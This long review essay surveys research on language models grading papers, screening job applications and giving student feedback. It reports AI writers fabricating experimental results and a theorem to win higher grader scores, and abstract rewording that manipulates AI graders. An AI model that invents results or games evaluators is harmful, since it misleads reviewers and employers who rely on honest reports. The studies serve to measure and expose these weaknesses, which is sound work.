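All three graders preferred the AI papers. The DeepSeek grader gave its own family's papers a smaller bonus than GPT-5.5 did, so this looks less like self-preference in the strict sense than like the general preference for model-written text that Laurito and colleagues found in product and film descriptions. When Li, Gu and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human papers while keeping the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

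Human readers did not share the preference. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared pairs of papers without knowing who wrote them. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The percentages correspond to 17, 10 and 3 judgements out of 30, and a split of 17 to 10 could easily be chance. The researchers also chose the 15 pairs where the graders had favoured the AI paper most. These pairs are likely to include the graders' largest errors, so people would probably disagree with the graders on them even if the graders were right on average. The check shows that the graders made some serious mistakes, but it doesn't show how often people would prefer the human papers overall.

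More worryingly, the AI papers reported experiments that nobody had run. Running them would have cost too much, so the writer model predicted the results, and the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the level in the matching human paper. Each grader still accepted more than half of these papers. A human reviewer who saw only the text could make the same mistake, but human authors rarely submit a full set of invented results, and a model can easily produce many.

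The two studies conflict less than they seem to. At the real conferences, one person was usually responsible for the paper and another for the score. In the simulation, models wrote and scored the papers without people, so their preference for model-written text directly affected the results.

### Similar reviews and high scores

A second reviewer adds most when they notice something the first missed. To see whether AI reviews offer this variety, Baumann and colleagues converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured how similar the lists were. Identical texts would score 1. Among reviews of different ICLR 2026 papers, those labelled as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. This difference is small, and it halved when they compared reviews of similar length. The difference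 grew slightly when they kept only the weaknesses and questions, so formulaic summaries are not the cause.

The effect was much larger when the researchers generated new reviews of 60 papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers.

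All the simulated reviews were generated with the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than AI reviews are in practice. Among the real reviews labelled as AI-generated, the most common phrase appeared in under 1% of them. The simulation is a better guide to what would happen if a conference ran one official AI reviewer on every paper.

The simulated reviews also gave inflated scores. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1 on papers to which human reviewers gave 4.3, even though both models had instructions to apply very high standards. A conference could correct for constant inflation by raising its acceptance threshold, so how well the scores rank papers matters more. AI scores correlated with human scores about as weakly (0.15) as human reviewers' scores correlated with each other, which was 0.14 on the same papers and 0.18 across the whole conference. The two models' scores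 correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.49.

### Is predicting acceptance a fair test?

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted which papers ICLR 2026 would accept. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average AI score.

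Part of this gap probably arose because most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of several scores is more stable than a single score. The gap narrowed to 0.80 against 0.75 on the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind.

A more basic problem is that area chairs read the scores before they decide, so the scores influence the outcome they are supposed to predict. Suppose three people and one model score each paper at random, and the area chair accepts the half with the highest average scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average human score will predict acceptance with an AUC of about 0.92 and the AI score with an AUC of about 0.73, although neither contains any information about quality. With two people and two models, the average human score and the average AI score would each have an AUC of about 0.83.

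The figures of 0.82 and 0.71 are therefore poor evidence that human reviewers judge papers better. The comparison with at least two reviews of each kind is fairer, but the human advantage there could have several causes. Human scores may be more accurate. Area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-written. Or AI scores may have varied less from paper to paper and so had less influence on the average.

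Area chairs use models as well. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 49% of the area chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025 contained substantial AI text. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary was AI-assisted. Area chairs may just have used models more often to write up easy acceptances. They do not seem to have simply followed a model's advice, because GPT-4o by itself recommended accepting only 19% of a sample of papers, while the area chairs had accepted 47% of the same sample.

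A better test would use AI scores that no area chair had seen. Li, Gu and colleagues ran such a test to check the graders for *LLM-REVal*. On 100 past ICLR submissions, GPT-5.5 predicted 80% of the decisions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66%. The test was fairly easy, because half of the papers were low-scoring rejections and half were high-scoring acceptances. The decisions were also public, so the models may have seen them in training, which is why Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5.

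Even this would measure agreement with past committees, which is only a proxy for quality. Later outcomes would be a more independent check, but they arrive slowly and are hard to interpret. Baumann and colleagues cite a study of an earlier NeurIPS conference in which accepted papers' scores did not correlate with their later citations.

### Higher scores without new research

When an AI grader's score influences a decision, authors have a reason to write for the grader. To measure how much authors could gain, Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite the 60 papers without running any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and grader, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

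GPT graders tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which the researchers see as a sign of self-preference. But no Claude model rewrote any papers, so GPT graders may instead be easier to influence.

Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewriting models added 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust", than they removed, and 78% more hedging words, such as "may". The researchers also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, and found that some of the new material was invented. One paper had gained accuracy figures from an experiment that never took place, and another a theorem without a proof. The 0.45-point gain therefore came from both style and fabrication.

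The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity of their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, a large shift compared with the usual variation between pairs. Some convergence was likely because only two closely related models did the rewriting, and papers would probably converge less if authors used a wider range of models. But Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in grant proposals.

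Li, Zhang and colleagues changed much less of each paper, using an automated search to reword only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text, in 80 rejected conference papers. People wrote half of the papers and AI wrote the other half. The AI grader's average score rose by a statistically significant amount in about 38% of cases, and in more than 50% of cases where the grader had clearly rejected the paper at first. The statistically significant increases averaged 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini.

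Those averages leave out the papers where rewording failed, so the typical gain was smaller. The 38% success rate is based on the best of three kinds of rewording. With three attempts, up to about 14% of papers could pass the significance test by chance, so the true rate may be lower, though chance cannot explain most of the 38%. The graders were small models that the researchers set to reason only briefly.

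The method did less well on 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. It succeeded with four papers on Gemini and one on GPT. The researchers suggest that the abstract matters less in a longer paper. They also argue that inflated AI reviews could sway human editors, but they did not test this.

Rewording that worked on one model often worked on another, though less reliably. Human-written papers also gained more often than AI-written ones from the two kinds of rewording meant to stay faithful to the paper. AI-written papers may already be close to the style that the graders score highly.

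### Does rewriting make papers clearer?

The revised papers in *LLM-REVal* probably deserved part of their higher scores because they were clearer. Li, Gu and colleagues had a model revise the papers in response to AI reviews. Two people who checked 22 of the revisions judged that the new versions had dealt with 81 of the 174 problems that rewording could fix.

Clearer writing is a poor explanation for the higher ratings in the abstract study. The graders raised their ratings for soundness and contribution more than those for presentation, although the experiments and results were the same. The reworded abstracts were also no more fluent by the researchers' measure, the text's predictability to an older language model.

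*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested two aspects of style separately by rewriting 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Changing how proficient the English was had no effect on the overall ratings given by six AI reviewers, though four of them gave slightly better marks for clarity. This is roughly how a fair reviewer should behave. Changing how confident the writing sounded shifted the ratings systematically, even though confident wording is not evidence about the research.

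People may not find AI-edited text much better either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers compared human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated abstracts. Those who knew how each abstract was produced chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time, but those who did not know showed no clear preference. The readers' idea of a good mix of human and AI work seems to have influenced them more than the text did.

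The most direct test would be to have human reviewers score the original and rewritten versions without knowing which was which. Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Li, Zhang and colleagues did this, so it is unclear how much of the gain would also appear in human reviewers' scores.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

Baumann and colleagues' main argument against AI reviewers is that similar models share many of their errors. Human reviewers have different expertise and biases, they argue, so their mistakes partly cancel out in an average. This argument would hold even if models were as accurate as people.

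One reply is that human review is extremely noisy. The researchers acknowledge that in experiments at NeurIPS, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from another set of reviewers. With only three or four reviewers per paper, much of this noise remains after averaging.

Suppose each human reviewer's score is typically wrong by 2 points, independently of the others, and every model's score is wrong by the same 1 point. One model is then more accurate than one person. Averaging four people's scores reduces their typical error to 2/√4, or 1 point, which matches the model, and averaging 16 reduces it to half a point. With the usual number of reviewers, a consistent but biased model could therefore be as accurate as a human panel.

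Human errors are also partly correlated, because people in the same field share fashions and assumptions, but they are less correlated than models' errors. For a different kind of task, Kohli estimated that ten people's votes are equivalent to about four to six independent votes, and nine models' votes to about two.

The two AI reviewers' scores could correlate highly because both measure quality well. The correlations from the 60 papers allow a rough test of this. If human and AI scores were both noisy measurements of the same quality, the correlation between a human score and an AI score should be about √(0.14 × 0.49), or 0.26. It was actually 0.15, which suggests that the models agree partly on something that human reviewers do not value. But 60 papers is a small sample, and GPT-5.1's scores alone did reach the predicted 0.26, while Claude's reached only 0.12.

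Errors concentrated on one type of paper do more harm when authors resubmit. Suppose noisy human reviewers give a good paper a 50% chance at each conference. It then has a seven in eight chance of being accepted within three attempts. If every conference used models with the same bias against that type of paper, resubmitting would not help.

*LLM-REVal* found a possible bias against papers about the risks and failures of AI models. The researchers matched each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. All three AI graders scored the papers about risks and failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Over five rounds of revision, GPT-5.5's average score for some of these papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75. The researchers had picked those papers because their scores stayed low, so the matched comparison is better evidence. The three graders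 came from different companies, so an author could not avoid the bias by submitting to a conference that used another company's model.

The argument is also strong for manipulation, because authors can exploit a consistent bias but not random noise. Abstracts reworded for one model also worked on others, which suggests that authors may not need to know which grader a conference uses.

A shared bias does more damage when models write more of a paper's reviews. About one in five reviews at ICLR 2026 came from models, so most papers with an AI review also had human ones. If one of a paper's four reviews has a bias of 1 point, the average score moves by 0.25 points, but if models with the same bias write all four, it moves by the full point.

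## What do job applications reveal when models write and screen them?

An employer reads a cover letter mostly to judge how well the applicant would do the job, whereas a conference reviewer judges the paper itself. A good letter helps the employer only if good workers are more likely to send one. Models that write letters can therefore make hiring harder even when a person does all the screening.

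### How a letter can carry information

Economists call such a letter a signal, meaning something observable that reveals a hidden quality because people who lack that quality find it harder to produce. The idea comes from a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, and most later work applied it to education.

Suppose 100 people apply for a small programming job, and 20 are able. The job is worth $400 to whoever gets it. Writing a letter that addresses the job's details takes an able applicant $5 worth of time. The same letter takes a less able applicant $30 worth of time, because they have to work harder to understand the task. The employer picks at random from the tailored letters.

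If only the able applicants write a letter, each has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the job. That chance is worth $20 and the letter costs them $5, so they write. A less able applicant who also wrote one would gain about $19 but spend $30, so the less able don't write. Then a model becomes available that writes an equally good letter for anyone for 10 cents.

| | Before the model | After the model |
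|---|---|---|
| Cost of a tailored letter, able applicant | $5 | $0.10 |
| Cost of a tailored letter, less able applicant | $30 | $0.10 |
| Applicants who send one | 20 | 100 |
| Value of the chance it gives each sender | $20 | $4 |
| Probability that the employer hires an able person | 100% | 20% |

When models write cover letters, the letters are as good as before, but employers can no longer learn anything about the applicants from them. Applicants still send them because an employer might take a missing letter as a sign of carelessness.

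The signal fails in this example because applicants no longer differ in how much effort the writing takes. Easier writing could also help an employer, for instance if some able programmers had struggled to describe their skills in English. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an assessor's mistakes. Data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

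### Letters on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short online jobs by submitting a price and a brief letter. The sample covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

The researchers measured tailoring by having Meta's Llama 4 model answer nine questions about each letter, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details of the job. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter got no points on them if it was nearly a copy of another letter by the same worker.

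Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a one-standard-deviation increase in this score improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering their price by $26, a large effect given that the average winning price was $113. By mid-2024, the same increase helped as much as a $15 price cut.

The older letters seem to have been informative for the reason Spence's theory gives. A worker's letters scored higher when that worker spent longer on the application, though the average was only about a minute and a half. Hired workers who had spent longer also finished more of their jobs with a five-star rating. Among later letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower, and scores no longer predicted five-star work. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, so scores may still be weakly related to five-star work, but a relationship even half as strong as before is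 unlikely.

One concern is that Llama scored the letters, and models often favour model-written text. It gave letters from the AI tool an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert checked a small sample against human readers, and Llama's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other. A second study offers better reassurance because it measured tailoring without a model.

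### Employers stop trusting the letter

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications on the same website between January and September 2023. They measured how many words each cover letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. In April 2023 the website gave members on its more expensive plans a button that produced a tailored letter. Employers could not see who had used it.

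Workers used the tool for about 17% of all letters after its launch, and submitted more than three quarters of those within a minute. Workers whose earlier letters were the most generic improved the most, much like the less able applicants in the example.

A callback on this website means the employer opens a private chat with the applicant. After the tool's launch, a given amount of tailoring was associated with a 52% smaller increase in callbacks, and tailoring was no longer detectably related to job offers. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Workers who still wrote careful letters themselves therefore got less credit for them, although some of those who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead.

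Within the first month, employers gave less weight to tailoring in applications. Those who had hired on the website before cut that weight by about half, and the rest cut it by a little over a quarter.

The 52% is probably not the effect of this one tool. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, and the figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, without an unaffected market as a control. The figure may also understate the total loss, because ChatGPT was already available when the data begin.

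Employers relied more on work histories instead. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise past reviews, became 22% stronger. This response is sensible, but it favours established workers over newcomers.

Both studies use the same website, where past reviews are unusually easy to see. *Labor market signals* reports similar results from two field experiments on cover letters. Models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but those applicants received no more interview invitations, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered little. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using models placed more value on good letters written by people, though in practice they would first need to know which letters those were.

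### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert's most striking figures come from a simulated job market without application letters. They first estimated each worker's ability and the lowest pay the worker would accept, using pre-ChatGPT data on the prices workers asked and the time they spent applying. In the simulation, workers competed on price, and employers saw only that price and a few facts such as country and reputation.

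Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. One main reason was that able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did worse when price mattered more. The other was that employers had little to replace the letters with, since reputation and the other visible facts explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

| Result | Study | Type of evidence |
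|---|---|---|
| Value of a more tailored letter fell from $26 to $15 | Galdin and Silbert | Observed |
| Tailoring became 52% less predictive of callbacks | Cui and colleagues | Observed |
| Reputation became 22% more predictive of callbacks | Cui and colleagues | Observed |
| No clear change in overall hiring or wages | Cui and colleagues | Observed, over about five months |
| Top fifth hired 19% less often, bottom fifth 14% more often | Galdin and Silbert | Simulated |
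| Average wages 5% lower | Galdin and Silbert | Simulated |

The simulation describes an extreme case in which letters carry no information, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. "Ability" is also an estimate from the model, since nobody tested the workers. Cui and colleagues did not observe the predicted fall in wages, but they studied a short period in which letters still had some value. The 19% is best read as an estimate of what would happen if letters became worthless and employers found no new source of information.

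### When a model reads the résumé

Many employers now use models to screen applications. In the hiring experiment mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 real résumés written before generative AI became common. They removed the short summary at the top of each one and had several models write a new summary from the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job description.

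After adjustment for quality, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the gap between how often a model chooses its own summary and how often it chooses the human one. With a gap of 82%, the model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9% of the time.

The strength of this evidence depends on the adjustment for quality. The main method used measurable features of the text, such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, which are rough measures of how well a summary describes someone. Before adjustment, the largest gap was 98%, which means the grader chose the human summary in only about 22 of the 2,245 pairs. The adjusted figure for a grader like that depends on very few cases.

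The summaries also differed in content. One applicant's own summary was mostly about having a friendly attitude and wanting a job in customer service. The models' versions mentioned a degree, software skills or fluency in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. A grader given only the summaries had good reason to prefer the models' versions. This advantage would probably shrink if the grader had the full résumé, because the same facts appear further down.

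Two further checks make it less likely that the models prefer their own summaries simply because those summaries are better. In one, people compared summaries without knowing who had written them, and the three models tested as graders still chose their own summaries in cases where people preferred the human one. This check was small, with three people judging 30 pairs each for every comparison. In the other, the models were told only to polish the human summary, without adding or removing anything. The preference was weaker but persisted in most models, and for some the gap still exceeded 90%. I put more weight on the second check because it comes closest to holding content fixed.

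Most of the effect that remains after adjustment looks like a general preference for model-written text, so "self-preference" may be too narrow a name for it. When models compared their own summaries with those by other models, the adjusted gaps were much smaller and went in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points, Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own by about 18 points.

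Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, the screening model picked four of ten résumés. These came from five candidates, who each submitted one résumé with their own summary and one with a summary written by the model. Depending on the occupation, the résumés with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so wording would usually matter less between them than between two résumés from the same person.

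### Two remedies

The researchers tried telling the grader to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. They also tried a majority vote among the grader and two very small Llama models. The last row of the table shows the calculated result if the two extra voters voted at random.

| Adjusted gap in favour of the grader's own summary | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
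| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| Vote with two coin tosses | 41% | 40% | 36% |

Two voters choosing at random would together outvote the grader a quarter of the time, which would halve any preference it has. Most of the improvement from voting could therefore come from added noise, and the smaller of the two Llama models did choose almost at random in the main experiment. Random votes would also overturn a quarter of the grader's sound decisions, so voting may make screening fairer between writers but worse at finding good candidates. The instruction is easy to add and doesn't have this drawback, but it worked well on only one of the three models.

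### Newer models and fuller applications

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with mostly newer ones, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. Every letter came from a model, so the study doesn't retest the preference for AI writing over human writing.

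The graders largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they scored the letter alone, a writer's average advantage ranged from +0.45 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. When they also had the résumé, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points, and self-preference ranged from roughly zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For comparison, well-matched candidates scored about 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones on their résumés alone.

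Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues gave letters by Llama 3.1 8B to the 25 candidates with the best résumé scores for each job, and letters by DeepSeek V3.2 to the other 25. About two of the top 25 would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model, and the difference in models displaced about 1.8 more. This was the worst of all the pairings, and real applicants would not divide so neatly between models.

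The major chatbots have free versions, so the researchers' concern that poorer applicants will be stuck with small local models seems doubtful. An employer can't pick a fair screener from a single ranking, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased grader when it was given only letters and the least biased when it was also given résumés.

When they saw only the letter, all nine graders rewarded its similarity to the job advertisement, and this was the feature rewarded most. It is close to the tailoring that employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to within a month of the AI tool's launch. Those employers could see that polished letters had suddenly become common. A model that scores each application separately cannot detect this change, so it may go on rewarding tailoring long after it has stopped being informative, unless someone changes the model's instructions.

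### Two separate losses

Employers can lose information because they can no longer use the text to tell able applicants from the rest. Applicants can also lose out because the screener sorts them by which tool they used. In the earlier example, all 100 applicants now send a tailored letter and 20 of them are able. Suppose 60 of them, including 12 of the able ones, used a model whose style the screener prefers, and the screener picks ten of those 60. On average two of the ten will be able, so the employer does no worse than with a random draw from all 100. But the eight able applicants who used something else had no chance of being picked.

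When the screener also has useful information, such as a résumé, a preference for applicants who used certain tools harms the employer too, because it screens out some of the stronger candidates. This happened in the test by Pagan and colleagues.

A less biased screener, or giving every applicant the same writing model, would reduce the unfairness between applicants who use different tools. Neither would make the letters informative again, and a shared model would probably make them even more alike. To judge ability, employers need evidence that able applicants can still provide more easily than others, such as a work sample or a record of past jobs. Sites like Freelancer.com already have such records, but people applying for their first job don't have one.

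## Does feedback still help students and employees improve?

People with no work record build their skills in education and in their first jobs, where teachers and managers tell them how to do better. Of the five purposes of assessment, helping the author improve depends most on who did the work. A funder can back a good proposal no matter who drafted it, but a student learns little from comments on an essay without acting on them.

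### How feedback leads to learning

Learning from feedback usually takes four steps. The person attempts a task, finds out where the attempt fell short, revises it, and applies the lesson to later work.

In one American economics course, for example, students wrote about a tax on farmers' water use, and some discussed only its effect on consumers. A comment asked them who bears the burden of the tax. A student who works out that producers also bear part of it, and revises the essay to say so, is more likely to consider both consumers and producers when the next question is about petrol.

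If a model does some of this work, the student misses part of the process:

| Who does the work | What the student misses | What can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the draft and the student revises it | Finding out what they would have got wrong | The text and the student's editing |
| The student writes the draft and a model revises it | Practice in fixing the problem | The text, and the student's understanding if they study the changes |
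| A model writes and revises | Nearly everything | The text |

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise each of 1,375 student essays from a public dataset under three sets of instructions. The revised essays were substantially better by the study's measures, although the students took no part in the revision.

The essays also became more alike. The variation in how they connected their ideas fell by 70 to 78%, which would leave a teacher with fewer clues about what each student needs to practise. The effect depended on the instructions, and more specific ones made the depth of argument vary more between essays. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5, which measured the variation, is closely related to the model that revised the essays.

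### Better drafts, same test scores

Students can also write and revise their own work while a model helps only with the comments. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the economics course, which had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. A program based on a language model checked each draft against a rubric and suggested comments, which the assistants could accept, edit or discard. For the first assignment, a random half of the students received comments written with the program's help, and the other half received comments the assistants wrote without it. The groups swapped for the second assignment.

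Scores rose by 23 percentage points between drafts when the assistants wrote their comments with AI help and by 17 points when they wrote them without it. After adjustment for the first draft and other factors, the advantage of AI help was 5 points, or half a standard deviation. The assistants spent about as long on each essay in both conditions, but they wrote 286 words per essay with the program's help and 157 without it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the amount of feedback.

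Students then took a test on the same economics, and human markers graded it without knowing who had received which comments. The AI-assisted comments made no difference to the results, and the estimate is precise enough that a benefit of much more than one percentage point is unlikely. The extra improvement in the essays therefore brought no measurable extra learning, although the comments may still have taught students something, since both groups received feedback.

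Lu, Ju and colleagues suggest that students practised each idea too little, since a rubric item gave them roughly one chance to apply it. Alternatively, the essays may have improved less than the scores imply. GPT-4o scored both drafts with the same procedure that identified missing points for the assistants. If it missed a correct point in a first draft, the assistant might ask for that point, the student would restate it more explicitly, and the score would rise even though the student already knew it.

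An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgements, so the scores are reasonable overall. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors favoured the students who received AI-assisted comments.

### Comments from a teacher or a model

In that trial, a person approved every comment. Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues compared teachers directly with a model in *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (2025). They randomly assigned 90 students at the University of Zurich to receive comments from a teacher, a fellow student or GPT-4, without telling them which. The model had the lecture slides, readings and marking criteria. Four people then scored the original and revised assignments.

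| Quality after revision, adjusted for the first draft | Average first draft | Teacher's comments | GPT-4's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentation (out of 4) | 2.56 | 3.04 | 2.59 |
| Formal quality, such as referencing (out of 6) | 4.16 | 4.64 | 4.17 |

Students who received GPT-4's comments hardly improved on these two measures. All three groups improved by similar amounts on the accuracy and coverage of the content. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, but the gap in argumentation was large, at 0.82 standard deviations.

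The students still rated GPT-4's comments as fairer than the teachers', at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 6.7. Weidlich and colleagues suspect that the model's more supportive tone played a part. Student satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether comments work. Nearly all the students said they had used little or no AI for the assignment, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model also writes the draft.

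*Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found no such disadvantage with newer models. At the University of Padua, 47 groups of trainee teachers designed teaching projects. Each group received comments from either two instructors working together, OpenAI's o4-mini or DeepSeek R1, and then revised its project. The same instructors marked all the projects out of 30 without knowing which comments each group had received.

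| Source of comments | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| o4-mini | 23.8 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9 | 28.0 |

The researchers had decided in advance that scores less than one point apart would count as equivalent, and o4-mini met this standard. But 91% of the groups scored at least 27 after revising, so one source of feedback had little room to do better than another. When the researchers compared improvements instead of final scores, the result was much less certain, and the difference between the instructors and o4-mini could have been about 4 or 5 points in either direction.

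The result is still encouraging for AI feedback, because the models' comments were at least good enough to help most groups reach a high standard. The researchers credit much of this to a detailed rubric that the students helped write. However, a group's project can't show what each member learned.

Neither study tested whether students did better on their next assignment. *Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024), an older trial, did test this, and a person marked the later work. The trial randomly assigned 110 economics students in London to receive comments from an instructor, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The assignments built on one another; for example, a data analysis followed a literature review.

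Among students in the trial who opened their comments, those with comments from GPT-3.5 scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on later assignments than those with an instructor's comments, though the evidence was weak. Students with GPT-4's comments scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than the instructor's group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A true deficit of up to about 0.3 standard deviations would also fit the data, so the trial doesn't establish that GPT-4 was as good as the instructor. Both models are now far out of date, but researchers could use the same design to test current ones.

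### Speed, frequency and feedback for those who get none

These comparisons leave out some of AI's main advantages. In the Zurich study, every student waited seven days for comments, whatever their source, although a model could have responded within minutes. The teachers also had about 30 minutes for each assignment. At that rate, commenting on one assignment from each of the 138 students on the course would take 69 hours, which many universities can't provide.

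A Carnegie Mellon University study, *Impacts of Generative AI as a “Feedback Partner” on Students’ Writing*, tested whether more frequent comments help. It covered 424 students in 28 first-year writing courses in spring 2025. Some received comments from two fellow students. Others received comments from Microsoft's Copilot, either once or twice, with the second round after they had rewritten their opening paragraphs. Only the students who used Copilot twice improved significantly more than those who received comments from fellow students.

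The university assigned whole courses to each type of feedback, and the overall difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The students who used Copilot twice also did an extra round of rewriting, and that practice may have helped them as much as the comments did. But instant feedback made the extra round practical. Students still did the work themselves, because the instructions prevented Copilot from writing text for them and they had to revise without AI.

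How AI feedback compares with an expert teacher's matters less for people who would otherwise get none. Inoshita and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Meyer and colleagues of 459 German secondary school students. Students who received comments from GPT-3.5, now an old model, revised their work better and were more motivated than those who received no feedback. A pupil whose teacher has no time to comment on drafts, or an adult studying alone, could benefit in the same way.

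### Marks for essays that a model wrote

A mark is also feedback. A student who gets a high mark for an essay a model wrote may believe they have a skill they lack. If the grader favours model-written essays, students who write their own may conclude that their work is worse than it is.

ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests, found that its automated grader, e-rater, gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. The essays had polished language, but their ideas were often limited. E-rater relies on measurable features of the writing and is not a large language model, so the finding may not apply to newer graders.

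*When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of grader, all trained on human essays, on 15,437 essays by people and 3,023 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Graders built on pretrained language models scored the GPT essays 10 to 15% higher on average than the human ones, while older kinds of grader scored the human essays higher. People had not marked the GPT essays, so those essays may have deserved the higher scores.

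Neither result shows that current graders favour a model's essay over an equally good one by a student. Testing this would require pairs of essays, one by a model and one by a student, that people had given the same mark.

Model-written essays can also score higher for a reason unrelated to who wrote them. Cardiff University reports that AI graders raised the marks of weak essays and lowered those of strong ones. This pattern can look like favouritism if the model-written essays are weaker on average, as with the leniency towards weak papers in peer review.

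The same tendency makes marks less useful to students who do their own work. According to the University of Cambridge, when people had given essays a 75, a solid first-class mark, every AI system in another study marked them several points lower on average. Marking like this would give strong students too little credit for good essays and weak students too little warning.

Adjusting an AI grader to match human judgement can make it more useful. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a study in which a model scored essays on seven qualities, including grammar, style and clarity. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of them probably written by AI, and the researchers weighted the seven scores to match these ratings. This weighting can keep good grammar from counting for too much, but it can't correct a score that is too high for model-written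 text.

### Performance reviews

Employees often begin a performance review by assessing their own year. Their manager then writes an evaluation, and the two discuss it. Writing the self-assessment can make an employee think about what went well and badly, and writing the evaluation can make the manager recall specific examples. If both ask a model for a draft, they may finish the paperwork without the employee thinking about the year or the manager recalling examples.

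Companies have begun to use AI in performance reviews. JPMorgan, for example, lets managers write reviews with its help, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025). Executives and management experts told Bloomberg Law that AI could save time and produce more useful feedback than managers give on their own. They also warned that relying on it too heavily could turn reviews into "workslop", polished text with little substance.

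Chrysanthos Dellarocas, a professor of information systems at Boston University, expands on this warning in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (2026). Managers have always had incomplete knowledge of their employees' work, but vague or generic reviews were easier to spot before AI gave every review the same fluent, confident tone. Suppose a manager has worked closely with one employee and attended only two meetings with another. With a model's help, both may receive a convincing page about their "strategic thinking", although the manager has almost no evidence for the second. The second employee can't learn much from that review, and a promotion committee can't easily tell which of the two is better supported.

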